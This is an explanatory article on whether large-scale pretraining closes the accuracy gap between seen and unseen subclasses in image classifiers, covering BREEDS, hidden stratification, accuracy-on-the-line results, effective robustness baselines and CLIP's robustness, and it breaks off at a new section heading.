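# Does large-scale pretraining close the accuracy gap between seen and unseen subclasses?

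## Subclasses, subpopulation shift and large-scale pretraining

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. The labels are usually broad, and "dog" covers several hundred breeds. If every photograph labelled "dog" in the training data shows a poodle or a terrier, the classifier may label new poodles and terriers very accurately but mislabel a Dalmatian. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses this example to introduce a set of tests for the problem. The classifiers in its main tests learned only from the task's labelled photographs. Many developers now start from a model already trained on a very large, general collection of images, which is called large-scale pretraining, and such models make fewer mistakes of this kind. It is less clear how much of the problem pretraining removes, and whether the improvement comes from the range of the data, the amount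 of it, or the way developers adapt the model afterwards.

A classifier that stays in use for long enough will encounter subclasses that its training data lacked. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a wildlife-monitoring classifier. Biologists keep cataloguing new species, and many of them belong to a genus or family for which the classifier already has a label. Santurkar and colleagues mention unexpected weather for self-driving cars and unfamiliar diagnostic set-ups in hospitals. In all these cases one of the existing labels is correct, as "dog" is for a Dalmatian, so the problem differs from detecting images that fit none of the labels.

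### Superclasses, subclasses and hidden stratification

A superclass is a broad label, and a subclass is a narrower category within it. Training data often records only the superclass. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) point out in *No Subclass Left Behind* that models trained on such coarse labels often perform very unevenly across subclasses. If the test data also lacks subclass labels, a developer sees only the average performance and can't easily notice the differences.

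This is called hidden stratification, a term that *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) applied to X-rays and scans. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours. The paper's most worrying case is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. A chest X-ray model had an overall AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.87. When a radiologist sorted the pneumothorax cases by whether the image showed a chest drain, the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. A drain is the treatment for the condition, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, who were in the most danger. The overall figure hid this failure because 80% of the cases had drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes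 medical systems that still perform well on average but fail on clinically meaningful subsets, which the available patient and scan records do not always identify.

### Two problems under one name

That model's training data included untreated pneumothorax, but less of it, and drains offered an easy cue. The Dalmatians in the opening example were missing from the training data. Researchers call both situations "subpopulation shift", which causes confusion. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, the term means that the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. Santurkar and colleagues use it for test subclasses that are absent from the training data.

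Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the two into one framework. They treat an image x as a set of core features c, which determine the label y, plus attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = P(c | y) / P(c) × P(a | y, c) / P(a | c) × P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the features that define the label, and the last is how common the label is. The middle factor, which usually causes the problems, measures how much more often an attribute occurs with this label than it does in general. In Waterbirds, a standard test of telling waterbirds from landbirds, most waterbirds in the training data have water behind them. A water background therefore raises the middle factor well above one for "waterbird", whatever the bird looks like. A correlation like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called spurious.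 The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

For an absent subclass, P(a | y, c) = 0 in the training data, so reweighting cannot help. A developer who knows about the 56 unusual birds in Waterbirds can count each of them many times over, but can't do the same for Dalmatians if the training set has none. Yang and colleagues accordingly class Waterbirds as a case of spurious correlation and imbalance, and put Living-17, one of the BREEDS tasks, under a separate heading for attributes missing from training.

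The two problems also need different measures. For groups that are rare or confounded, researchers mostly report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For absent subclasses, the basic measures are source accuracy, measured on new images of the subclasses in the training data, and target accuracy, measured on images of the unseen ones. The subclass gap is the difference between the two accuracies.

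### How BREEDS measures the gap

Measuring a subclass gap requires knowing exactly which subclasses the model trained on. Santurkar and colleagues controlled this with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand fine-grained classes. They grouped these classes into superclasses and treated the original classes as subclasses.

ImageNet's hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, but grouping by meaning makes poor visual categories. WordNet puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", and its branch for dogs is 25 times the size of its branch for cats. The researchers therefore edited the hierarchy by hand, removing abstract nodes, moving categories of similar breadth to the same level and giving each node a single parent. They then picked a level, drew an equal number of subclasses for each superclass, and split these at random into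 a source half for training and a target half for testing. In Living-17, the source dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the target dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons. The source bears are sloth bears and American black bears, and the target bears are brown bears and polar bears.

Because the source and target subclasses come from the same dataset, differences in how the photographs were collected should contribute little to the accuracy gap. The gap also depends on how the subclasses are split. Target accuracy fell considerably further when the researchers deliberately made the target subclasses less closely related to the source ones than in a random split.

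Models trained from scratch, meaning from random initial weights on the source data alone, lost more than 30 percentage points in most cases. The figures for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, are typical:

| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Subclass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 |
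| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 |

Training methods meant to make models more robust, such as erasing random patches of each image, raised the share of accuracy retained on unseen subclasses by a few points at most, and some lowered it. Another experiment kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained only its last layer on labelled target images, which raised accuracy on the Living-17 target subclasses from 58.2% to 86.0%. The network had evidently already learned much of what distinguishes the new animals, and a good part of the failure came from the final step, which maps features to labels. Retraining that layer doesn't solve the problem in practice, because it requires target labels that a deployed model lacks.

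To test whether the unseen subclasses are simply harder to classify, the researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each annotator saw two unlabeled groups of source images, 20 from each of two superclasses, and then sorted 12 new images between them. The annotators' accuracy dropped only slightly when the new images came from unseen subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the drop was within the margin of error. Choosing between two groups is easier than choosing among 17, so the researchers also scored their best model on pairs. The model was more accurate than the annotators on source images but less accurate on target images.

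The comparison uses a fair task but doesn't fully account for people's prior experience. The researchers withheld the group names to stop people from relying on prior knowledge, but an adult who sees bloodhounds and Pekinese will probably think "dogs", and has already seen many other breeds. The human result therefore shows that the categories are visually coherent, but not that anyone could learn "dog" from two breeds.

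Newer network designs show a similar gap when trained from scratch. Su and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with five architectures. Their ResNet-50 scored 89.2% on the source half of Living-17 and 56.8% on the target half, while ConvNeXt-T, a much more recent design, scored 89.4% and 57.3%. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points across BREEDS and two other sets of everyday images, but by only 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs where the training data held 3,427 species under 25 labels. Su and colleagues link the size of the loss to how densely the training data samples each label. The results are consistent with this, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

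They also found that the models' confidence gave little indication of the drop in accuracy. On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 32 points, but its average confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen label, fell by only 9 points. When the researchers degraded familiar images with blur, noise and similar corruptions until accuracy fell by the same amount, confidence fell by 19 points.

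### Pretraining, CLIP and adaptation

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before applying it to a particular task, so that it has less to learn from the task's labelled data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) cite an example in which pretraining a ResNet-50 on unlabelled ImageNet images raises its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, from 94% to 98%.

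Most of this research centres on CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. One network turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each text. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched combinations of image and text. N was 32,768, so training pushes a photograph captioned "our Dalmatian at the beach" closer to its own caption than to 32,767 others. Some of those may well mention other dogs, so the captions can teach distinctions that the label "dog" leaves out.

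The same networks can classify images with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description for each label, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and the text network turns each description into a vector. A new image gets the label whose vector is closest to its own. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. Accuracy depends on how the descriptions are worded. "Boxer" alone could mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and adding "a type of pet" improved accuracy on a dataset of pet photographs.

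If labelled data for the task exists, there are two common ways to use it. Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a final linear layer. The classifier is f(x) = vᵀg(x), where g(x) is the vector of pretrained features for image x and v holds the trained weights. For Living-17, this means running the photographs of sloth bears, bloodhounds and other subclasses through the frozen network, recording the features, and fitting a logistic regression that sorts them into the 17 superclasses.

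Full fine-tuning changes g as well. It starts from the pretrained weights, usually with a randomly initialized final layer, and continues training the whole network on the same photographs. The features can then adapt to the task, which normally improves source accuracy. But the only bears in those photographs are sloth bears and black bears, so how fine-tuning affects the features of polar bears is a separate question.

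### What "unseen" means after pretraining

For a model trained from scratch, an unseen subclass is one that never appeared in its training data. With pretraining, a subclass absent from the task's labelled data may have been common in the pretraining data, but researchers still call it unseen.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. For Living-17 they used a network pretrained without labels on ImageNet, which is where BREEDS gets its target subclasses, so the network had already processed pictures of brown bears and polar bears. With CLIP the overlap may go further, because captions can name the breed. Radford and colleagues gathered their data by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, and they added every WordNet entry not already on the list. The ImageNet classes are WordNet entries, so the search terms included the names of the BREEDS subclasses. Each term was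 allowed up to 20,000 pairs, but the number actually found for a name such as "papillon" could be lower.

The term "zero-shot" has the same ambiguity. In computer vision it had usually meant recognising object categories a model had never encountered, and Radford and colleagues explicitly widened it to cover unseen datasets. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) object to the wider use in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They estimated how often 4,029 concepts occurred in several pretraining datasets, found that models did better on the more frequent ones, and concluded that much of CLIP's success comes from having seen the test concepts during pretraining.

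A model can still learn little about a subclass that appears in its pretraining data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP-based models after fine-tuning and found that the presence of a very similar image in the pretraining data only weakly predicted success on a test image. A much better predictor was how closely the pretrained model already matched the image to the text of its correct label.

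When a pretrained model correctly classifies a Great Pyrenees as a dog after labelled training on bloodhounds and Pekinese, it may have generalised from two breeds to a third, or it may have already learned the third during pretraining. The difference hardly matters for sorting pet photographs, since the label is right either way, but it matters a good deal to a biologist with a newly catalogued species, which no caption in an older dataset can have named.

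## How accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data

Pretraining usually raises both source and target accuracy. A pretrained model that recognises more unseen breeds may therefore just be a better classifier overall, with target accuracy no higher than expected from its source accuracy. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how much target accuracy normally rises with source accuracy.

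For many models and many kinds of shift, the relation is close to a straight line once both accuracies are on a suitable scale. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, documented this pattern, and researchers now call it by the paper's title. Older theory gave little reason to expect it. The standard guarantees have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where acc is the accuracy of model f, D is the source data, D′ is the target data, and d is a measure of how far apart they are. If d is 0.3, a model with 90% source accuracy could have any target accuracy from 60% to 100%. Two models with the same source accuracy could land at opposite ends of that range.

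### Fitting the line

Miller and colleagues trained many models on data from the same source, varying the architecture, the training algorithm, the amount of data and the random seed. They measured each model's accuracy on new images from the source and on the shifted data. They plotted each model as a point, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the vertical axis, and fitted a straight line through the points.

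Before fitting the line, they rescaled both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, Φ. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The probit transform therefore maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1, and 97.7% to about 2.

The transform matters because accuracy has a ceiling. Going from 50% to 54% removes 8% of a model's errors, while going from 95% to 99% removes 80% of them. Both steps are four points of raw accuracy, but on the probit scale the first is 0.10 and the second 0.68. Suppose, as an invented example, that every model's target probit is its source probit minus 0.5:

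| Source accuracy (%) | Source probit | Target probit | Target accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63.4 | 16.6 |
| 90 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78.3 | 11.7 |
| 95 | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87.4 | 7.6 |
| 99 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 96.6 | 2.4 |

The raw accuracies of these five models lie on a curve. A straight line through the last two would predict a target accuracy of about 7% for the first model, which scores 40.3%.

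The gap in this example shrinks from 20 points to 2, although all five models follow the same rule. Higher source accuracy alone can shrink the subclass gap, so a smaller gap is weak evidence that a model handles unseen subclasses in a new way. Researchers instead look for models above the line, and they call the distance above it "effective robustness".

### The 2021 results

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The table gives R² for some of their tests. R² is the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for, and it would be 1 if every model fell exactly on the line.

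| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set that imitates the original | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures with CIFAR-10's labels | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set that imitates the original | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects, computer-rendered objects | The same kind of images with altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
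| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs (pretrained models) | Photographs from new camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam (models trained from scratch) | Photographs from new camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

For satellite images, a model's ordinary accuracy on the source data closely predicted even its worst-group accuracy on the target data. The fit was much looser for camera traps, especially among models trained from scratch.

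The researchers then varied one factor at a time for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2. They changed model size and other settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the images. R² was 0.99 in each case. Larger models, longer training and more source data moved a model along the line but not above it, and the same held for four other shifts, including the satellite images. If this pattern applied to dog breeds, a developer who collected more photographs of poodles and terriers could expect accuracy on Dalmatians to improve only as much as the line predicts. But none of these tests deliberately withheld subclasses, so they can't establish that accuracy on unseen breeds follows a line.

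### Pretrained models on and off the line

Pretraining adds data from outside the source, but it only sometimes broke the pattern. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite images. These networks had higher source and target accuracy than networks trained from scratch, but they stayed on the same line, so their target accuracy was no higher than their source accuracy predicted.

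On the camera-trap photographs, pretrained networks followed a separate line from those trained from scratch. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affected where they fell. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help with a new camera angle because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints. Satellite images are always taken from directly above, so that variety would help less with them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

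ImageNet classifiers can label CIFAR-10 images without training on them if their choices are restricted to CIFAR-10's ten categories, all of which occur in ImageNet. Tested this way, these pretrained models formed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the original and new test sets. Because they had never trained on CIFAR-10, their smaller drop suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting the source too closely. Some drop remained, so the new test set is probably also harder.

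Two zero-shot CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary CIFAR-10 line and below the ImageNet classifiers' line. Linear probes on CLIP generally stayed closer to the ordinary line than zero-shot models did. Two models tested on small images are weak evidence about CLIP as a whole, but they show that a zero-shot model can stay close to the line.

### A Gaussian model of why lines arise

To explain the pattern, Miller and colleagues worked out a case simple enough to solve exactly. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, drawn from a Gaussian with centre yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx. The quantity yθᵀx, which is positive whenever the classifier is right, has mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The source accuracy is therefore Φ(θᵀμ / σ‖θ‖), and the probit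 transform strips off the Φ:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now the data shifts. The class centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Repeating the calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/γσ) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is typically small, of order 1/√d. The paper's theorem bounds a classifier's distance from the line by (β/γσ)√(2 log(2/δ)/d) with probability at least 1 − δ. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the slope is 0.7, so a classifier with 95% source accuracy should have a target accuracy of about 87.5%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the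 same line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

The argument assumes that θ is independent of Δ, which may not hold after pretraining. A model may learn nothing from labelled poodles and terriers about how Dalmatians differ from them, but it might learn this from a large collection of web photographs. If pretraining tilts θ towards Δ, the second term becomes positive and the model rises above the line. The theory is consistent with both outcomes that Miller and colleagues saw in pretrained models, but we can't use it to predict which will occur for a given dataset.

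The theory predicts that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data should break down if the shift changes the data's covariance (its pattern of variation) by more than an overall scale factor. Adding plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images changes the covariance in this way, and R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

Mania and Sra offer a different explanation, based on how models' errors overlap. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, by Teney, Lin and colleagues, summarises their account as saying that the two accuracies follow a linear trend when the same kinds of example are about as likely in the source as in the target, and when weaker models seldom get right what stronger models get wrong. Unseen subclasses fit the first condition poorly because, by definition,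 they are absent from the source data.

A model need not fall on the line. If the model in the invented example with 95% source accuracy and 87.4% target accuracy guessed at random among ten classes on half of all inputs, its accuracies would fall to 52.5% and 48.7%. The line predicts a target accuracy of only 33% at that source accuracy, so the model would be far above the line despite being worse on both kinds of data. Being above the line is therefore useful only if target accuracy is also high.

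### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception in the 2021 study is Camelyon17, a set of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Models must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and the target patches come from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so source accuracy was of little use for choosing between them. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation.

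Using the same dataset, Teney and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023) froze ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, further passes raised source accuracy slightly but lowered target accuracy. The trend vanished when they pooled all ten networks and looked only at the tenth pass, and they argue that earlier studies missed it by sampling models in this way. The trend was clearest in additional classifiers they trained to rely on different features from one another. Ordinary training rarely produces some of these classifiers, so they are better evidence of which trade-offs are possible than of which ones a developer would encounter.

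The team found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where the target measure was worst-group accuracy. A model that relies on the background in Waterbirds gains source accuracy but mislabels waterbirds on land. The inverse pattern appeared with both linear probing and full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining did not prevent it.

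Teney and colleagues propose that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Under mild shifts, source and target accuracy rise together. As shifts grow, source accuracy stops predicting target accuracy and then becomes misleading, and under the most extreme shifts every model fails. They describe this ordering as informal, but it is consistent with the results above, where the tightest linear fits came from test sets that closely imitate the original.

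Wrong labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) flipped some labels at random in a set of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label. They then trained small networks until they fitted even the wrong labels. With few wrong labels, source and target accuracy rose together, but with many, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose. They also fine-tuned more than 400 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. When they corrupted each label with a probability of one half and the networks memorised the errors, the correlation was again negative. It was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when training stopped before the networks had memorised the errors. Few real datasets are that noisy, so the experiment is better evidence that wrong labels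 can reverse the trend than of how often they do.

The mechanism is that genuine features can't account for a wrong label. To memorise it, the model has to use nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task, and a shift in those features then disturbs its predictions. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved that a shift turns a correct positive prediction into an error with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

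Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

Here n is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M are bounds on the smallest and largest weights it gives them, and γ measures how directly the average shift opposes those weights. σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest score the classifier gives to any positive example. The theorem requires C ≤ nτγ. With everything else fixed, a larger n makes errors more likely. Extra training data can increase n because it brings more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one genuine feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of labels wrong, larger training sets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

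For groups that are present but rare in the training data, even a positive relation may be curved. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, plotted accuracy on a minority group against accuracy on the majority and found an upward-bending curve they call a "moon shape". The curve persisted across architectures, settings and training lengths, and it bent further when the training data had stronger spurious correlations. Judging models against a straight baseline would then be misleading for some of them, because part of their distance from the baseline would come from the bend.

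### Tests from 2025

*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests newer image classifiers on gradually increasing changes to a picture, reports that source and target accuracy are still positively correlated. It attributes the advantage of larger models to their higher source accuracy.

A similar pattern holds for language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved checkpoints, using loss, a measure of prediction error, in place of accuracy. Loss on general text predicted loss on tasks such as common-sense questions along a smooth curve. Changing the model size, the optimiser settings or even the architecture, from a transformer to the very different Mamba, hardly moved the curve, but changing the pretraining text moved it substantially. The study has no matched pair of source and target datasets, so it parallels the image results but does not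 replicate them. The link between performance on familiar and unfamiliar text is now so well established that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes its effect statistically before comparing language models across several shifted test sets.

The strongest recent challenge is that average target accuracy can hide large subsets on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one classified correctly. They then searched for such subsets and checked the result on models not used in the search. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all the images, but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them.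 Subsets with a clearly negative correlation varied widely in size, covering up to about half of a collection of online comments but only 6% of a set of sketches.

These subsets were not just the hardest examples, for which the correlation was close to zero, and random subsets kept the positive trend. But the search selects images because they reverse the trend, and the reversal was confirmed on new models but not tested on new images. The X-ray subset is also hard to describe in medical terms. One group of lung-lining conditions made up 68% of it, compared with 61% of the full set. The researchers wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation is "often" a product of pooling unlike examples, but in the published abstract they claim only that it "can be".

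Related results suggest that when accuracy on familiar data closely predicts accuracy on shifted data, the test may be easy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on spurious correlations. Under those conditions, the two accuracies should not have a strong positive linear correlation, yet they do on most leading benchmarks. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluates methods that estimate target accuracy without target labels, for example from how often models agree. These methods failed on subpopulation shifts with strong spurious correlations. They worked far better on single categories of an image dataset without such correlations, where their estimates had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

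Zero-shot vision-language models, such as CLIP, had positively correlated source and target accuracies even on the image subsets that reversed the trend for other models, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of robustness. The models had not trained on the source data for the task, so both the source and target data may have been new to them. Alternatively, both may have been in the pretraining data, since many of these datasets are public.

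## Effective robustness and the choice of baseline

Effective robustness is a model's target accuracy minus the target accuracy that a baseline line predicts from its source accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined it as

ρ(f) = acc_target(f) − β(acc_source(f)),

where f is the model and β(x) is the usual target accuracy of models with source accuracy x. If the line has slope a and intercept b on the probit scale, then β(x) = Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(x) + b). Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the ends of the accuracy scale in much the same way.

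In an invented example, the line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.4. A source accuracy of 80% has a probit of 0.84. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.4 gives about 0.36, which corresponds to a predicted target accuracy of 64.0%. A model with 80% source accuracy and 72% target accuracy therefore has 8.0 points of effective robustness.

Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc_target(f′) − acc_target(f), the target accuracy gained by changing model f into model f′. They argue that a useful change should raise both effective and relative robustness.

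### ImageNet models in 2020

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted the baseline to 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training, then compared it with models intended to be robust and models trained on much more data. The line fitted the ordinary models very well on ImageNetV2, which imitates the original test set (r² = 1.00), and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings (r² = 0.95).

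Most of the robustness methods helped little on these unaltered photographs. Many did help on images that the researchers had digitally blurred or otherwise corrupted, but robustness to such corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Training on more data was the main exception, though it did not always help:

| Model | Additional training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
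|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs in 11,000 classes | 76.2 | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1 | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million images from Google's JFT dataset | 88.3 | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same JFT dataset | 79.2 | −0.2 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | The larger ImageNet collection, with 21,841 classes | 84.8 | −1.4 |

Two models that used the same JFT images fell on opposite sides of the line, so the additional images can't have been the only factor. The gains were also small. The EfficientNet's accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one model trained on extra data was 29.1 points above the line, though others trained on extra data gained far less.

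A single straight line is not a suitable baseline for every test set. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ImageNet get almost all of these photographs wrong. Above that level, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines below and above that level, because with a single line, an effect of how the photographs were chosen would have looked like a difference in robustness.

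### CLIP's position above the line

A year later, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts from that study. Every zero-shot CLIP model was well above the line for ImageNet models, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the shifted data was up to 75% smaller than for those models. Their best model had the same ImageNet accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-101, so its advantage over that network on the shifted data did not come from higher ImageNet accuracy.

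The table compares this model with a linear probe on its features and with the previous table's EfficientNet, which was one of the strongest ImageNet models at the time. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe on CLIP | EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings of ImageNet classes | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 |
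| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |

The last three test sets contain only some of ImageNet's classes, which is why CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. Comparisons along a row are fair, but subtracting accuracies on these three sets from the ImageNet accuracies in the first row would not give a proper gap. On sketches, which cover all thousand classes, CLIP was 12.6 points more accurate than the EfficientNet despite being 12.1 points less accurate on ImageNet.

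Part of CLIP's advantage came from its flexible labels. Two of the seven test sets consist of video frames with broad labels such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. To recognise a person, an ImageNet classifier has to combine its scores for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver". This resembles the Dalmatian problem, since most people belong to none of those three subclasses. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. On one of these video sets, zero-shot CLIP scored 95.2% and the linear probe 68.7%. Writing labels to suit each test set raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, almost entirely through large gains on a few sets.

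Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained a linear probe on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted data fell slightly. The probe gained on ImageNetV2, whose creators had closely followed ImageNet's original collection procedure, and lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. In the post announcing CLIP, OpenAI compared ordinary ImageNet models to students who pass an exam by studying only past papers, and offered the linear-probe result as a test of this idea. The result is consistent with the idea, but in the paper Radford and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently say whether the probe's gain came from spurious correlations.

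### Gains from being worse on the source

As the earlier example of a guessing model showed, a model can rise above the line by losing source accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that this happened with some networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. They tested whether these networks still recognised an object in neighbouring video frames that look almost identical to people. On one video set, the networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest neighbouring frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

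Fine-tuning can remove effective robustness. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured pretrained models repeatedly during fine-tuning. Models with larger pretraining datasets were above the line partway through, but their effective robustness vanished by the time training converged. Their target accuracy need not have fallen, because a model whose source accuracy keeps rising can return to the line while its target accuracy stays the same or improves. Models with effective robustness also correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

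Lower source accuracy cannot explain all of CLIP's advantage. If two models have the same source accuracy, the baseline predicts the same target accuracy for both, so any difference in their effective robustness is a difference in target accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP had higher target accuracy than the ResNet-101 at the same source accuracy. It also did better on the shifted data than a version of CLIP with a classifier trained on 16 labelled images per class, though the two had about the same ImageNet accuracy.

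The same effective robustness can also mean different things at different source accuracies. On the invented line above, a model with 99% source accuracy has a predicted target accuracy of 95.5%, so even a perfect target score would give it only 4.5 points of effective robustness. The model with 80% source accuracy could have up to 36 points. Comparing effective robustness across models is therefore safest when their source accuracies are similar.

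### Which data count as familiar to CLIP

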